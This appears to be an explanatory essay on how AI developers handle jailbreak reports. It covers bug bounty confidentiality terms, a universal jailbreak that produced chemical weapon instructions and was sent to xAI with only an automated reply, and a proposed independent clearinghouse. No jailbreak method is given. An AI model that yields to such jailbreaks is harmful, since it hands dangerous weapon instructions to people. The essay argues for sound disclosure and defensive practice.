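In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers usually grade jailbreak reports by rules that outsiders cannot see, and have an incentive to play the reports down. They want each company to publish its grading rules and allow appeals to an independent expert. A senior manager would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so his organisation might benefit from more outside review. The proposal is still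 sensible, because the public could see how often a company overruled the experts.

The rules for reporting also affect what the public learns. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they have been repaired. Secrecy protects the public until a jailbreak is repaired. After that, it mostly protects the company's reputation, and it may prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

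Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing, which may discourage people who would need weeks to find a serious flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that three other companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A company that ignores such reports can truthfully say that it has confirmed no serious jailbreak, so a judge who hears that statement should ask how many reports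 the company received and what it did with each.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that reports eventually go to an independent clearinghouse, which would grade them, warn every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a limited period for repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, but developers can still choose not to take part.
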